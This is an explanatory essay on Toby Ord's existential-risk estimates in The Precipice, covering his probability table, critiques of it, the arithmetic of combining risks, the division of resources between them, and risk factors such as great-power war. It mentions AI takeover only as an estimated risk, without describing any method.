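# Toby Ord's account of how existential risks combine, and of the factors that raise or lower them

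## Ord's estimates and the judgement behind them

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord surveys the threats that could end humanity's future, from asteroid impacts to artificial intelligence (AI), and puts a probability on each. He wrote it at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The title is his name for the period since the invention of nuclear weapons. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he explained that the risks humanity poses to itself in this period far exceed the natural ones. He estimates a chance of about 1 in 6 that humanity will not get through the next hundred years. The book also explains how separate risks combine into such a figure, and how conditions like war between great powers can raise it even if they are unlikely to destroy humanity themselves.

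Ord defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, or a dystopia from which it never escapes. An *existential risk* is a risk of such a catastrophe, and the existential risk from a single threat is the chance that the threat causes one. *Total risk* is the chance that at least one existential catastrophe happens within the period, here the hundred years from 2020. Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. For example, if the climate passes a point this century after which nobody can prevent a permanent collapse next century, the catastrophe counts as happening this century.

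### The estimates

The book's summary table gives these figures for the hundred years:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks together** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
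| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All anthropogenic risks together** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total risk** | **1 in 6** |

*Anthropogenic* risks, those arising from human activity, make up nearly all of the total. "Unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. The "other" row includes nanotechnology, dystopian scenarios and microbes brought back from other planets.

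Probability theory is used to combine the rows into the total, but most of the rows are judgements. Ord acknowledged this in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He had tried to keep his subjective estimates separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and he did not think his discussion of each risk would compel readers to accept his number. He gave numbers anyway because words like "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten, and it seemed to him almost irresponsible to write a book on the subject without telling readers which he meant.

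### Natural risks and the survival record

Ord's estimates for natural risks have the firmest support. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. Humanity did survive, so a risk that high is not credible. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance would be about 82%, which fits humanity's survival well. The argument covers all natural hazards, including those nobody has discovered yet.

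In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival record to set limits on the natural extinction rate. They assumed a constant rate μ per year, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and looked for the values of μ that would make the actual record too improbable. From 200,000 years of survival they concluded that the annual probability of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting the two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000. Per century, these bounds are roughly 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Only the last is close to Ord's 1 in 10,000, so the record of our own species is not enough to support his estimate without the longer record of the genus or other kinds of evidence. The paper provides some other evidence,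 as its bounds agree with mammalian extinction rates and with the lifespans of other hominin species.

Humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck, because only a species that has survived can look back on its record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this survivorship bias by adding a step that humans must reach before they can study their past, such as language or science. If that step arrives by chance at a constant rate, the correction moves the bounds by less than a factor of 2. This is because, where extinction rates are high, the few lineages that reach the step mostly reach it early and so look back on a short record. The bias becomes severe only if the step takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, which the researchers find implausible.

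The argument applies best to extinction and less well to permanent collapse or dystopia. It also applies only loosely to natural pandemics, because air travel now spreads disease faster and medicine fights it better. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he found it hard to be sure how these changes balance, and he left his estimate for such pandemics in the same range as the natural risks. The record provides no reassurance about threats that earlier humans never faced.

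### The anthropogenic entries

Here Ord had to reason case by case. He later explained in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that he kept nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 partly because there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. He had expected to show that the existential risk from climate change was negligible, but found this harder than he had thought.

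Ord estimates that the existential risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times that from natural ones, and he attributes the difference to intent. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and it favours killing the host only so far as that helps them spread. A weapons programme or a cult that wants to kill everyone can aim directly at mass death.

Ord's 1 in 10 figure for AI is the product of two probabilities. In the book he starts from the expert community's view that there is something like an even chance of AI agents outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. His evidence was a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which he also described in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI systems could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the interview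 Ord gave the second probability, a 1 in 5 chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future through that transition.

Ord based the 1 in 5 on an analogy (humans control the planet because of their intelligence, and something more intelligent might displace them) and on the difficulty of giving AI systems human values, not on a survey. Elsewhere in the interview he placed the chance of losing control only "somewhere between 5% and 95%". Multiplying that range by one half gives 2.5% to 47.5%. Ord counts a permanent loss of control as the catastrophe, so the 1 in 10 is not an estimate of extinction. He doubts that an AI system that had gone badly wrong would want to kill everyone.

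Ord put the risk from unforeseen sources at 1 in 30. He argued that people fifty or a hundred years ago would have found it very difficult to name what now look like the greatest dangers, so it would be odd to put the risk from unknown ones close to zero. Asked why his figure was not higher, he admitted that he had "less ability to defend in that direction".

All of these figures assume that humanity responds to the risks. Ord expects near misses and visible signs of the power of AI and biotechnology to alarm people into action. If the world mostly kept ignoring the dangers, his best guess for the total would be about 1 in 3. He compares the two cases to Russian roulette with one bullet and with two. He uses 1 in 6 as his headline figure because a probability ordinarily means one's best guess at what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define. The 1 in 6 therefore depends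 on a political forecast as well as a technological one, and a reader who expects less of governments than Ord does should start from a higher figure.

### How wide is the margin?

Koehler noticed that the less precedent a threat in the table has, the higher Ord rates it. Ord agreed that the connection was strong. Precedent supplies data that can confirm a low rate, and without it, bad outcomes cannot be ruled out. He rejected starting with a tiny probability and waiting for proof, which he thought might have some use in scientific debate but was not how a rational person forms beliefs. He also conceded that new evidence could change his highest estimates the most.

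The book's stated margin is narrower than this would suggest. Ord writes that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found this surprisingly precise. There are data and established models for asteroids, but for most other risks Aird thought that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might still be appropriate after a decade of study. A reader of Aird's post suggested that "a factor of 3" may simply restate Ord's claim that he has the order of magnitude right, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can be off by at most the square root of ten, about 3.2. That would explain the number, but it doesn't address Aird's doubt about whether Ord could be that sure of the order of magnitude.

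Aird also could not tell what the largest row, "Unaligned AI", covers, so two people who accept its 1 in 10 estimate may still disagree about how dangerous AI is. The row might cover only systems that pursue their own goals against their operators. It might also include systems that try to obey but make catastrophic mistakes, faithfully serve a malicious owner, realise values humanity would reject on reflection, or destabilise something else, such as nuclear deterrence. Ord concentrates on an AI system seizing control, but he also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse. If the 1 in 10 leaves those out, and they are not negligible, his figure for AI as a whole should be higher.

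Other people's estimates differ from Ord's by far more than a factor of 3. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates lists Ord's alongside those from a survey taken at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The survey's median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%, close to Ord's total. The medians for individual risks were 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear wars, the last being ten times Ord's figure. James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of the book, put existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. His AI figure is 200 times lower than Ord's and his pandemic figure more than 16,000 times lower, though the latter covers only extinction. Fodor gave these figures only to illustrate his disagreement and asked readers not to take them very seriously, and other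 researchers have criticised his inputs. Agreement between estimates is weak support for them because, as Aird warns, many of the estimators had talked to one another or seen each other's figures.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions, to persuade one another. The median expert ended at 6% for human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster at 1%; for extinction caused by AI the medians were about 3% and 0.4%. These are lower than Ord's figures, but the comparison is loose, because his period runs twenty years longer and he counts collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, which matters most for AI. It is more troubling that the participants' estimates converged very little over months of argument.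 AI experts alone can differ enormously. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal shows a survey on extinction within five years in which their answers ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

### The optimizer's curse

In June 2026 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, gave a reason to think that Ord's highest estimates are too high, which a wide spread does not show by itself. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies a known statistical effect, the optimizer's curse, to lists like Ord's. If threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B one of 1%, and a researcher estimates them at 2% and 1.1%, then A tops the list because the researcher overestimated it eightfold. In general, the top entry in a ranking of noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate, even if every estimate was individually unbiased.

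To gauge the size of the effect, titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. The model draws their true probabilities from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones rare, with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million. It then multiplies each true probability by a random error that stays within a factor of 100 about two thirds of the time. Over thousands of runs, the top-ranked threat typically had an estimated probability of 1 in 100 and a true probability nearer 1 in a million. The median overestimate was more than 50,000-fold with 100 threats and about 1,000-fold with only 10.

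A second version mixed well-grounded threats with speculative ones, whose risk estimates had larger errors. The speculative threat with the highest estimate appeared 175 times as dangerous as the well-grounded threat with the highest estimate, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war.

In the comments, dan.pandori objected that the model's true probabilities spanned much too small a range and its errors probably too large a one, and that these choices fully explained the result. The arithmetic supports much of this objection. With an exponent of 2, the true values have a standard deviation of less than half an order of magnitude, against two orders for the errors, so the estimates contain almost no information from the start. In reply, titotal reran the model with a wider range of true risks and smaller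 errors, and the median overestimate was still over 100-fold. He or she also cited surveys in which the highest and lowest answers differ by 11 orders of magnitude, as a sign that people's guesses vary more than the dangers do.

Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model rules out dangerous threats by assumption and has no process for updating on evidence. The default settings support the first point. Under them, the chance that even one of the 100 threats truly exceeds 1% is about 1 in 1,000, so a real 10% risk would almost never appear, whatever the evidence for it. Jack_S added that several people had identified the danger from AI independently, often well before anyone ranked or quantified it, so it had not been singled out by a chance overestimate. In the post, titotal had already partly answered this by arguing that the community that studies existential risk is so closely knit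 that one early overestimate could have spread through it, and that debate cannot correct errors the way experiments do.

The direction of the effect is hard to dispute. Its size depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between threats, and titotal concedes that there is no easy way to validate the model. The size matters for the conclusions drawn from Ord's table. Ord argues in the book that a sceptic who puts AI risk at 1 in 100 is not far from him in practice, since either figure would make it a key global priority. A hundredfold correction to his 1 in 10 would leave 1 in 1,000, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. A correction by a factor of 50,000 would leave 1 in 500,000, close to his estimate for asteroids. The order of the list is more robust than the numbers. As the commenter MaxReith pointed out, if all the estimates are equally noisy, the top-ranked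 threat is still the best bet, even if its figure is greatly inflated. That no longer holds if some estimates are much noisier than others, as they surely are in Ord's table.

### Ord's revisions

In a February 2024 talk, Ord revisited four of the risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range means less existential risk because most of that risk lay in the extremes. Ord noted that humanity's own actions had improved the emissions path, while the narrower range meant that the danger had been smaller all along.

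Nuclear risk had gone up. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. The last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had withdrawn from the field.

For pandemics and AI he found many changes but no clear direction. Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but risky research on pathogens continued much as before, and language models were making dangerous biological knowledge easier to obtain. On AI, he thought the race between the largest technology companies was bad, but he welcomed the new attention from governments. AI development had also shifted to language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text and are not inherently agents,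 so the scenario at the centre of his chapter no longer applied directly. But he expected that people would be able to build powerful agents from these models, and developers have since done so.

Ord gave no new numbers because, he explained, the originals were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had changed by that much. Estimates this coarse can stay the same through an invasion, a pandemic and a transformation of AI.

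The talk also bears on his assumption that humanity will respond. Covid was the kind of warning he had expected to spur people to act, yet spending on defence against future pandemics was, in his words, "disappointingly weak in the UK and even worse in the US". By contrast, existential risk from AI moved within 16 months from an academic concern to a subject of summits and executive orders, without any catastrophe to prompt it.

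## How separate risks combine into a total

A future that contains two existential catastrophes counts only once towards total risk. How Ord's entries combine therefore depends on how often the same future would contain more than one catastrophe. If that never happened, one could simply add the entries. If the risks were independent, so that learning whether one happens did not change the chance of the others, the chance of surviving them all would be the product of the separate survival chances:

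total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the individual risks. And if the smaller catastrophes happened only in futures where the largest happened too, the total would equal the largest risk alone.

These totals were calculated from Ord's rounded entries as a check and do not come from his book. Adding the risks gives 19.0%, treating them as independent gives 17.8%, and assuming they overlap completely gives 10%, which is the entry for unaligned AI. If the entries are right and the list is complete, the total must be between 10% and 19%, however the risks are related.

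Ord's 1 in 6, or 16.7%, is slightly below the figure for independent risks. Positive correlation also lowers the total, because catastrophes that cluster in the same futures leave more futures free of any. In *The Precipice*, Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, by a "red team" of four readers who spent seven weeks looking for faults in the chapter, highlights this line. Ord's expectation is plausible because risks share causes and remedies. A war between great powers could raise several risks at once, and a world that takes one danger seriously probably takes others seriously too.

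The match with 1 in 6 is weak evidence of correlation, though, because rounding could explain it. An AI entry between 1 in 11 and 1 in 12 would round to 1 in 10 and give a total of 1 in 6 with fully independent risks. A common cause would also have to be very strong to change the total much. If humanity is equally likely to turn out careful or careless, and carefulness halves every risk in the table while carelessness increases each by half, the total drops only from 17.8% to 17.6%. If carefulness removed every risk and carelessness doubled them all, the total would still be 16.8%.

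The total depends far more on the largest estimate, the one for AI, than on the correlations between risks. If the other estimates stay the same and the risks are independent, an AI risk of 1% gives a total of 9.6%, and an AI risk of 20% gives 27%. Varying the AI estimate alone within Ord's margin of error, a factor of 3 either way, gives totals from about 12% to 36%. Raising the nuclear war estimate tenfold adds less than one percentage point. For a reader deciding whether to believe Ord's total of 1 in 6, examining the AI estimate is therefore much more useful than examining the correlations.

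### Why larger risks matter more than in proportion

In Appendix D of the book, Ord explains that the benefit of removing one risk depends on the other risks humanity faces. Removing a 10% risk cuts total risk by 10 percentage points if it is the only risk. If there is also an independent 50% risk, removing the 10% risk cuts the total by only 5 points, because half of the time the other risk would destroy humanity's potential anyway.

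When risks are independent, removing a larger one reduces the total disproportionately. For example, independent risks of 10% and 20% give a total risk of 28%. Removing the 20% risk lowers the total by 18 percentage points, to 10%, while removing the 10% risk lowers it by only 8 points, to 20%. The larger risk is twice the size of the smaller one, but removing it reduces the total 2.25 times as much.

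Let S be the chance of surviving all the risks, and pᵢ the probability of catastrophe from risk i. Without risk i, the chance of survival would be S/(1 − pᵢ), so removing that risk adds S × pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The fraction pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) is the odds of the catastrophe. Since S is the same whichever risk one removes, the benefit of removing a risk is proportional to its odds. For risks of 20% and 10%, the benefits are in the ratio 1/4 to 1/9. For risks of 10% and 90%, the benefits are 1 and 81 percentage points.

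Ord notes that the effect nearly vanishes when all the risks are small, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal. With risks of 1% and 2%, removing the larger lowers the total risk 2.02 times as much as removing the smaller. Most of Ord's estimates are about that small. His AI risk is 111 times his nuclear risk when measured by odds, compared with 100 times when measured by probability.

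Correlation can matter more here than it does for the total. Ord recommends a check on any conclusion about priorities: assume that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and see what changes. Applied to his own entries, it gives these figures, in percentage points:

| | No two ever happen together | Independent | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 19.0 | 17.8 | 10.0 |
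| Cut from removing AI risk | 10.0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Cut from removing engineered pandemics | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Cut from removing nuclear war | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 |

AI ranks first in every column. If the risks overlap completely, it is the only one worth removing, because the other catastrophes happen only in futures where an AI catastrophe happens too. Nobody believes the overlap is complete, but this extreme shows that positive correlation strengthens the case for working on the largest risk.

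The comparisons above use probability alone, which assumes that one existential catastrophe is about as bad as another. *Total existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defends this assumption by arguing that the difference in value between extinction and permanent collapse is small compared with how far both fall short of a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. It lists two exceptions. The first is a catastrophe that creates suffering on an astronomical scale, which would be much worse than the others. The second, which Ord points out, is that some risks are more likely in worlds with high potential. AI, for example, can destroy humanity's prospects but can also improve them, and total risk measures only the chance that it destroys them.

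### Do people see this?

The arithmetic of Appendix D is simple, but people may not apply it when they have to choose. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave 2,072 people the problem of dividing a budget among three independent risks. The goal is to maximise the chance of surviving all of them, the product

(s₁ + a₁v₁)(s₂ + a₂v₂)(s₃ + a₃v₃),

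where sᵢ is the present chance of surviving risk i, vᵢ is the share of the budget spent on it, and aᵢ is its "addressability", the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance.

The goal is to maximize the product of the chances of surviving each risk, so proportional gains matter. If two survival chances are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, since 9% of 40% is 3.6% and 4% of 80% is only 3.2%. The first bit of money spent on a risk raises its survival chance (sᵢ) by a fraction proportional to its addressability (aᵢ) divided by sᵢ, so the best plan starts with the risk that has the lowest sᵢ/aᵢ. Spending on that risk raises its ratio. Once the ratio equals the next lowest, the plan divides further money equally between the two risks, and so on until the budget runs out.

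If two risks have survival chances of 20% and 40%, and the whole budget would add 40 percentage points to either, the best plan is to spend half the budget raising the first to 40%, then split the rest evenly. The first risk gets three quarters of the money, both survival chances end at 50%, and the chance of surviving both is 25%. An even split of the whole budget would give 24%.

In the first experiment, 783 Americans recruited online each solved six problems drawn from a set of 120, dividing an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They split the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets all the money and about 1.1 when all three get equal shares. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. The researchers' wording suggests that they calculated the entropy of each task's mean allocation.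 If so, averaging may explain some of the difference, because the mean can look even when individuals favor different risks.

The other finding, that participants took too little account of how likely each disaster was, is harder to explain that way. They did give more money to risks that responded well to spending, as they should. The researchers fitted a simple model with one weight for addressability and one for survival chance. The optimal allocations corresponded to weights of 2.98 and 3.63, and the participants' choices to 2.39 and 0.97. Participants had not simply misread the task as maximising the sum of the survival chances, because then they should have put everything on the most addressable risk.

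A second experiment tested whether a clearer presentation would help. One group of 797 saw the effects of spending as gains in the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of cuts in the chance of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance. Ranking the risks by this factor gives the same order as the optimal rule. Neither change improved the allocations, and the weight on survival chance fell to 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second. The multiplying factor seems mainly to have confused people, since 59% of those who started that version failed its attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

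Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk, so they don't have to compare projects one at a time. However, the participants in their study were members of the public, not policymakers, and the problems assumed that each additional dollar does as much good as the last, which the researchers call unrealistic.

The problems also involved far larger risks than Ord's. In the paper's illustration, the three disasters have chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. Vasco, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that if every risk is at most 10%, one can just add up the reductions and fund whatever buys the most reduction per dollar. Elga largely agreed. He calculated that if the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is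 worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. If the first chance is 80% instead, the advantage is about 24%.

Ord's table supports Vasco's side of this exchange. With Ord's estimates, a cut in AI risk lowers total risk about 11% more than an equal absolute cut in nuclear risk, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty about what any project achieves. For someone who puts AI risk at 50%, the cut in AI risk lowers the total about twice as much, and mistakes like those of the participants would start to matter.

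### Dividing resources between the risks

Ord's rule for dividing resources is simpler than the optimal plan in the experiment. He holds that the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to each one's contribution to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable (a given effort achieves as much on each) or if nobody knows which is more tractable. He thinks individuals and small groups should push the world's actual division towards this ideal, and that they will usually do this best by working on a single risk.

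If money were divided in proportion to Ord's risk estimates, AI would get a little over half, engineered pandemics about 18%, and nuclear war and climate change about half a percent each. Another 28% would go to the "unforeseen" and "other" risks, for which it is hard to name many projects. Aird noticed this mismatch in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, pointing out that the policy recommendations at the back of Ord's book include nothing specific to the "other" risks. He thought that broad work, such as research on priorities and better decision-making in institutions, might be the best way to address both categories.

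The red team objected that Ord gives no argument for the rule. In an endnote, he credits it to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt, but it appears only as a conjecture in what the team took to be the original source. The rule is easy to prove if returns are assumed to be logarithmic. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt refers to his earlier argument that the expected benefit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. Under logarithmic returns, the value of spending one more dollar on a risk is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already spent on it. The best division of spending makes that value equal across all risks, so spending must be proportional to risk.

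The rule fails if returns are not logarithmic. If benefits grew with the square root of spending, the best division would follow the squares of the risks, and AI would get nine times as much as engineered pandemics instead of three times. If returns were constant, as in the experiment, and all the risks were small, all the money should go to the cheapest risk reduction available. The rule is a reasonable default for someone who accepts logarithmic returns, but Ord's readers need to know that using it assumes such returns.

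The team also complained that Ord devotes much of the book to the size of the risks and hardly any to their tractability. They doubted that ignorance about tractability was the right starting point. Researchers understand biological threats fairly well, and the obstacles there are mostly engineering and policy problems, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. On that view, AI deserves less than its proportional share.

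However, Ord suggests in an endnote to the book that it may take about the same effort to change the odds of any event by a given factor. Halving the odds of a 10% risk lowers it by 4.7 percentage points, while halving the odds of a 0.1% risk lowers it by only 0.05, so the same effort would achieve a greater reduction in the larger risk. The team thought this point was important enough to belong in the main text. They also conceded that Ord may have been sensible not to estimate tractability, given how hard that is, and they praised the chapter's mathematics of combining risks.

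James Fodor, one of the sharpest critics of Ord's numbers, agrees that effort should be proportional to risk. In *Critical review of The Precipice*, he gives this as a reason why accurate estimates matter, since a danger a hundred times as great as another should get correspondingly more effort.

### Can the risks be separated at all?

A more basic objection is that the risks in the table can't be separated. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that researchers know too little about how societies and the Earth system work to clearly separate existential risks from lesser catastrophes, or direct risks from "risk factors", Ord's term for conditions that raise total risk. Hazards interact with each other, with weaknesses in society and with people's responses, and one failure can set off the next. A moderate volcanic eruption in the wrong place could do catastrophic damage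 by knocking out critical infrastructure, but an analyst who ranks eruptions by magnitude would overlook it.

In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Gideon Futerman, posting as Deogin (2022), similarly argued against treating risks as "quasi-independent". He imagined a deadly pandemic that spreads through global trade. Governments cut transport to contain it, and because climate change has already damaged harvests, the cuts lead to famines. The famines cause a collapse that neither the pandemic nor climate change would have caused alone. It is unclear which row of Ord's table this catastrophe belongs in.

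The arithmetic already deals with part of this objection, because it allows for conditions that make many catastrophes more likely. The total stays between 10% and 19% however the risks are correlated, provided that every catastrophe appears in some row. But if an estimator asks whether each hazard could destroy humanity's potential by itself, a catastrophe that needs several hazards at once may not appear in any row, and the true total could then exceed the sum. Adding a row for such combinations, with an independent risk of 1 in 30, would raise the total from 17.8% to 20.6%. Ord's row for unforeseen risks might cover some of them, and Futerman accepts that it shows some recognition of the problem.

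Every figure for the benefit of removing a risk assumes that removing it leaves the others unchanged, and correlation between risks does not justify that assumption. Futerman researches reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, which could reduce the danger from climate change but raise the danger of conflict between great powers. Assessing such a measure requires estimating the change in total risk directly.

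Ord replied in the comments that he was glad to have both approaches. He starts with the simplest model and adds complexity only to fix a glaring fault. He argued that simple models give clear results that others can check, and said he was happy to wait for people who prefer complex models to point to important findings. Haydn Belfield offered one that a list of hazards would probably have missed. Researchers studying how island nations would cope with global disasters had found that New Zealand grows plenty of food but depends on road transport to distribute it, and that the country had closed its only oil refinery.

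The finding is useful, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is. The scenario exercises Futerman recommends deliberately assign no probabilities, so they cannot produce an alternative to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. Cremer and Kemp would not mind the lack of such an alternative. They want researchers to ask how much a given process, in a given state of the world, adds to the overall chance of extinction, which is close to the question Ord asks about risk factors.

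## Risk factors and security factors, tested on great-power war

Ord divides total risk in two ways. His table sorts catastrophes by the hazard that finally destroys humanity's potential. The second way is to pick a condition of the world, such as hostility between powerful states, and ask how much lower total risk would be without it. A *risk factor* is a condition that raises total risk, whether or not it could cause an existential catastrophe itself, and a *security factor* is one that lowers total risk. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes passages in which Ord lists peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk as security factors. He thinks education and prosperity may also be security factors.

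### Measuring a factor

Let R(f) be total risk when a factor stands at level f. Then

contribution of the factor = R(present level) − R(minimum level).

For great-power war (direct war between the world's most powerful states), the minimum is a century of certain peace. If total risk is 16.7% now and would be 15% under certain peace, the factor contributes 1.7 percentage points. One can also calculate R(maximum level) − R(present level), the rise in total risk if the factor became as bad as it could be. The two differences may be very unequal. If treaties hold a danger near its minimum, it contributes almost nothing today, but total risk could rise sharply if the treaties failed. For a security factor, one can calculate how far total risk would fall if the factor rose to its maximum.

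Ord took the idea of risk factors from studies of the global burden of disease, which he knew from his earlier work on global health. These studies divide the world's ill health by disease, but they also estimate how much less there would be without a factor that contributes to many diseases, such as smoking. In 2021, particulate air pollution accounted for an estimated 8.0% of all healthy years lost, high blood pressure for 7.8% and smoking for 5.7%. As Our World in Data's *Risk ratios, odds ratios, risk differences* (2023) explains, a risk factor can matter because its effect is large or because it is common. Likewise, the contribution of great-power war depends both on how likely such a war is and on how much it would raise the chance of catastrophe.

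Adding the contribution of great-power war to Ord's table of risks would count some catastrophes twice. For example, a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen released during such a war is already counted in his row for engineered pandemics. In the same way, adding deaths from smoking to deaths from lung cancer would count a smoker's fatal lung cancer twice.

Factors also overlap with each other. Suppose there is a 4% risk of a catastrophe that can happen only if the great powers are at war and a treaty on biological weapons has collapsed. Either peace or restoring the treaty would remove all 4 percentage points, so the two factors' contributions add up to 8 points. If either condition were enough by itself and both were present, removing just one would change nothing, so both contributions would be zero. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that each factor's contribution is calculated with everything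 else held fixed, so eliminating a second factor after the first may reduce the risk by less than the second factor's calculated contribution.

A risk factor's contribution can still be compared with a single risk, since removing a risk also lowers the total by some number of percentage points. This partly answers a complaint in *A Critique of The Precipice*, which praises the idea of risk factors but finds no rule for combining it with Ord's other ways of ranking risks. The paper imagines one person who ranks AI first because its probability is highest and it might arrive without warning, and another who ranks nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity exposed to other dangers. Ord's formula puts that exposure on the same scale as the risk from AI, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give timing.

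Epidemiologists can compare millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers, but nobody has a sample of centuries with and without great-power war to compare. The red team asked how anyone could estimate causal effects on events with so little precedent, and Ord gives no method in the chapter beyond judgement.

### Where a factor can act

Conditions that could never destroy humanity's potential themselves can still make a catastrophe more likely at several points. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide an extinction into three stages, and Ord uses the same division. In the *origin* stage something starts to do damage, in the *scaling* stage the damage becomes global, and in the *endgame* it reaches everyone. Each stage has its own defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a disaster starts, response keeps it from spreading across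 the world, and resilience protects the people who are left. The probability of the whole sequence is

p(origin) × p(scaling, given origin) × p(endgame, given scaling).

Because the probabilities of the three stages multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. A factor that slightly raises all three can therefore raise the risk a lot. In the case of an engineered pandemic, a great-power war could make a state more willing to build the pathogen, stop governments from sharing information about the outbreak, and use up the food and medicine that isolated survivors would need. If the war raised the probability at each stage by only 26%, the risk would double.

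Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, also include conditions that reduce humanity's ability to respond among the risk factors. The stages already cover these conditions, since a weaker response raises the probability of scaling, but they show that a factor can raise risk without starting a catastrophe.

### Ord's tenth

In the book, Ord asks readers how much of their own estimate of total risk would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not fight each other in the next hundred years. His own answer is "something like a tenth", or about 1 in 60 if total risk is one in six. He told Wiblin and colleagues that peace would allow more international cooperation and that countries would build fewer weapons. He also believes that the threat of great-power war was behind most of the existential risk of the last century.

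At 1 in 60, great-power war contributes about 17 times as much existential risk as the table's entry for nuclear war and about 170 times as much as all natural risks together. Only the entries for AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories are larger. Ord said that effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, tend to admire someone who works on asteroids but not to see someone who tries to ease tensions between China and America as one of their own. He wanted the comparison to correct this attitude.

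Since Ord puts nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, nearly all of the 1 in 60 has to come from the other risks. If peace affected only the risk from AI, it would have to cut that risk from 10% to about 8%. If it lowered every risk by the same proportion, it would have to cut each by about a tenth. Neither cut is far-fetched, but the red team counted the estimate among the claims that the chapter supports poorly or not at all, though it granted that many of these claims are intuitively plausible.

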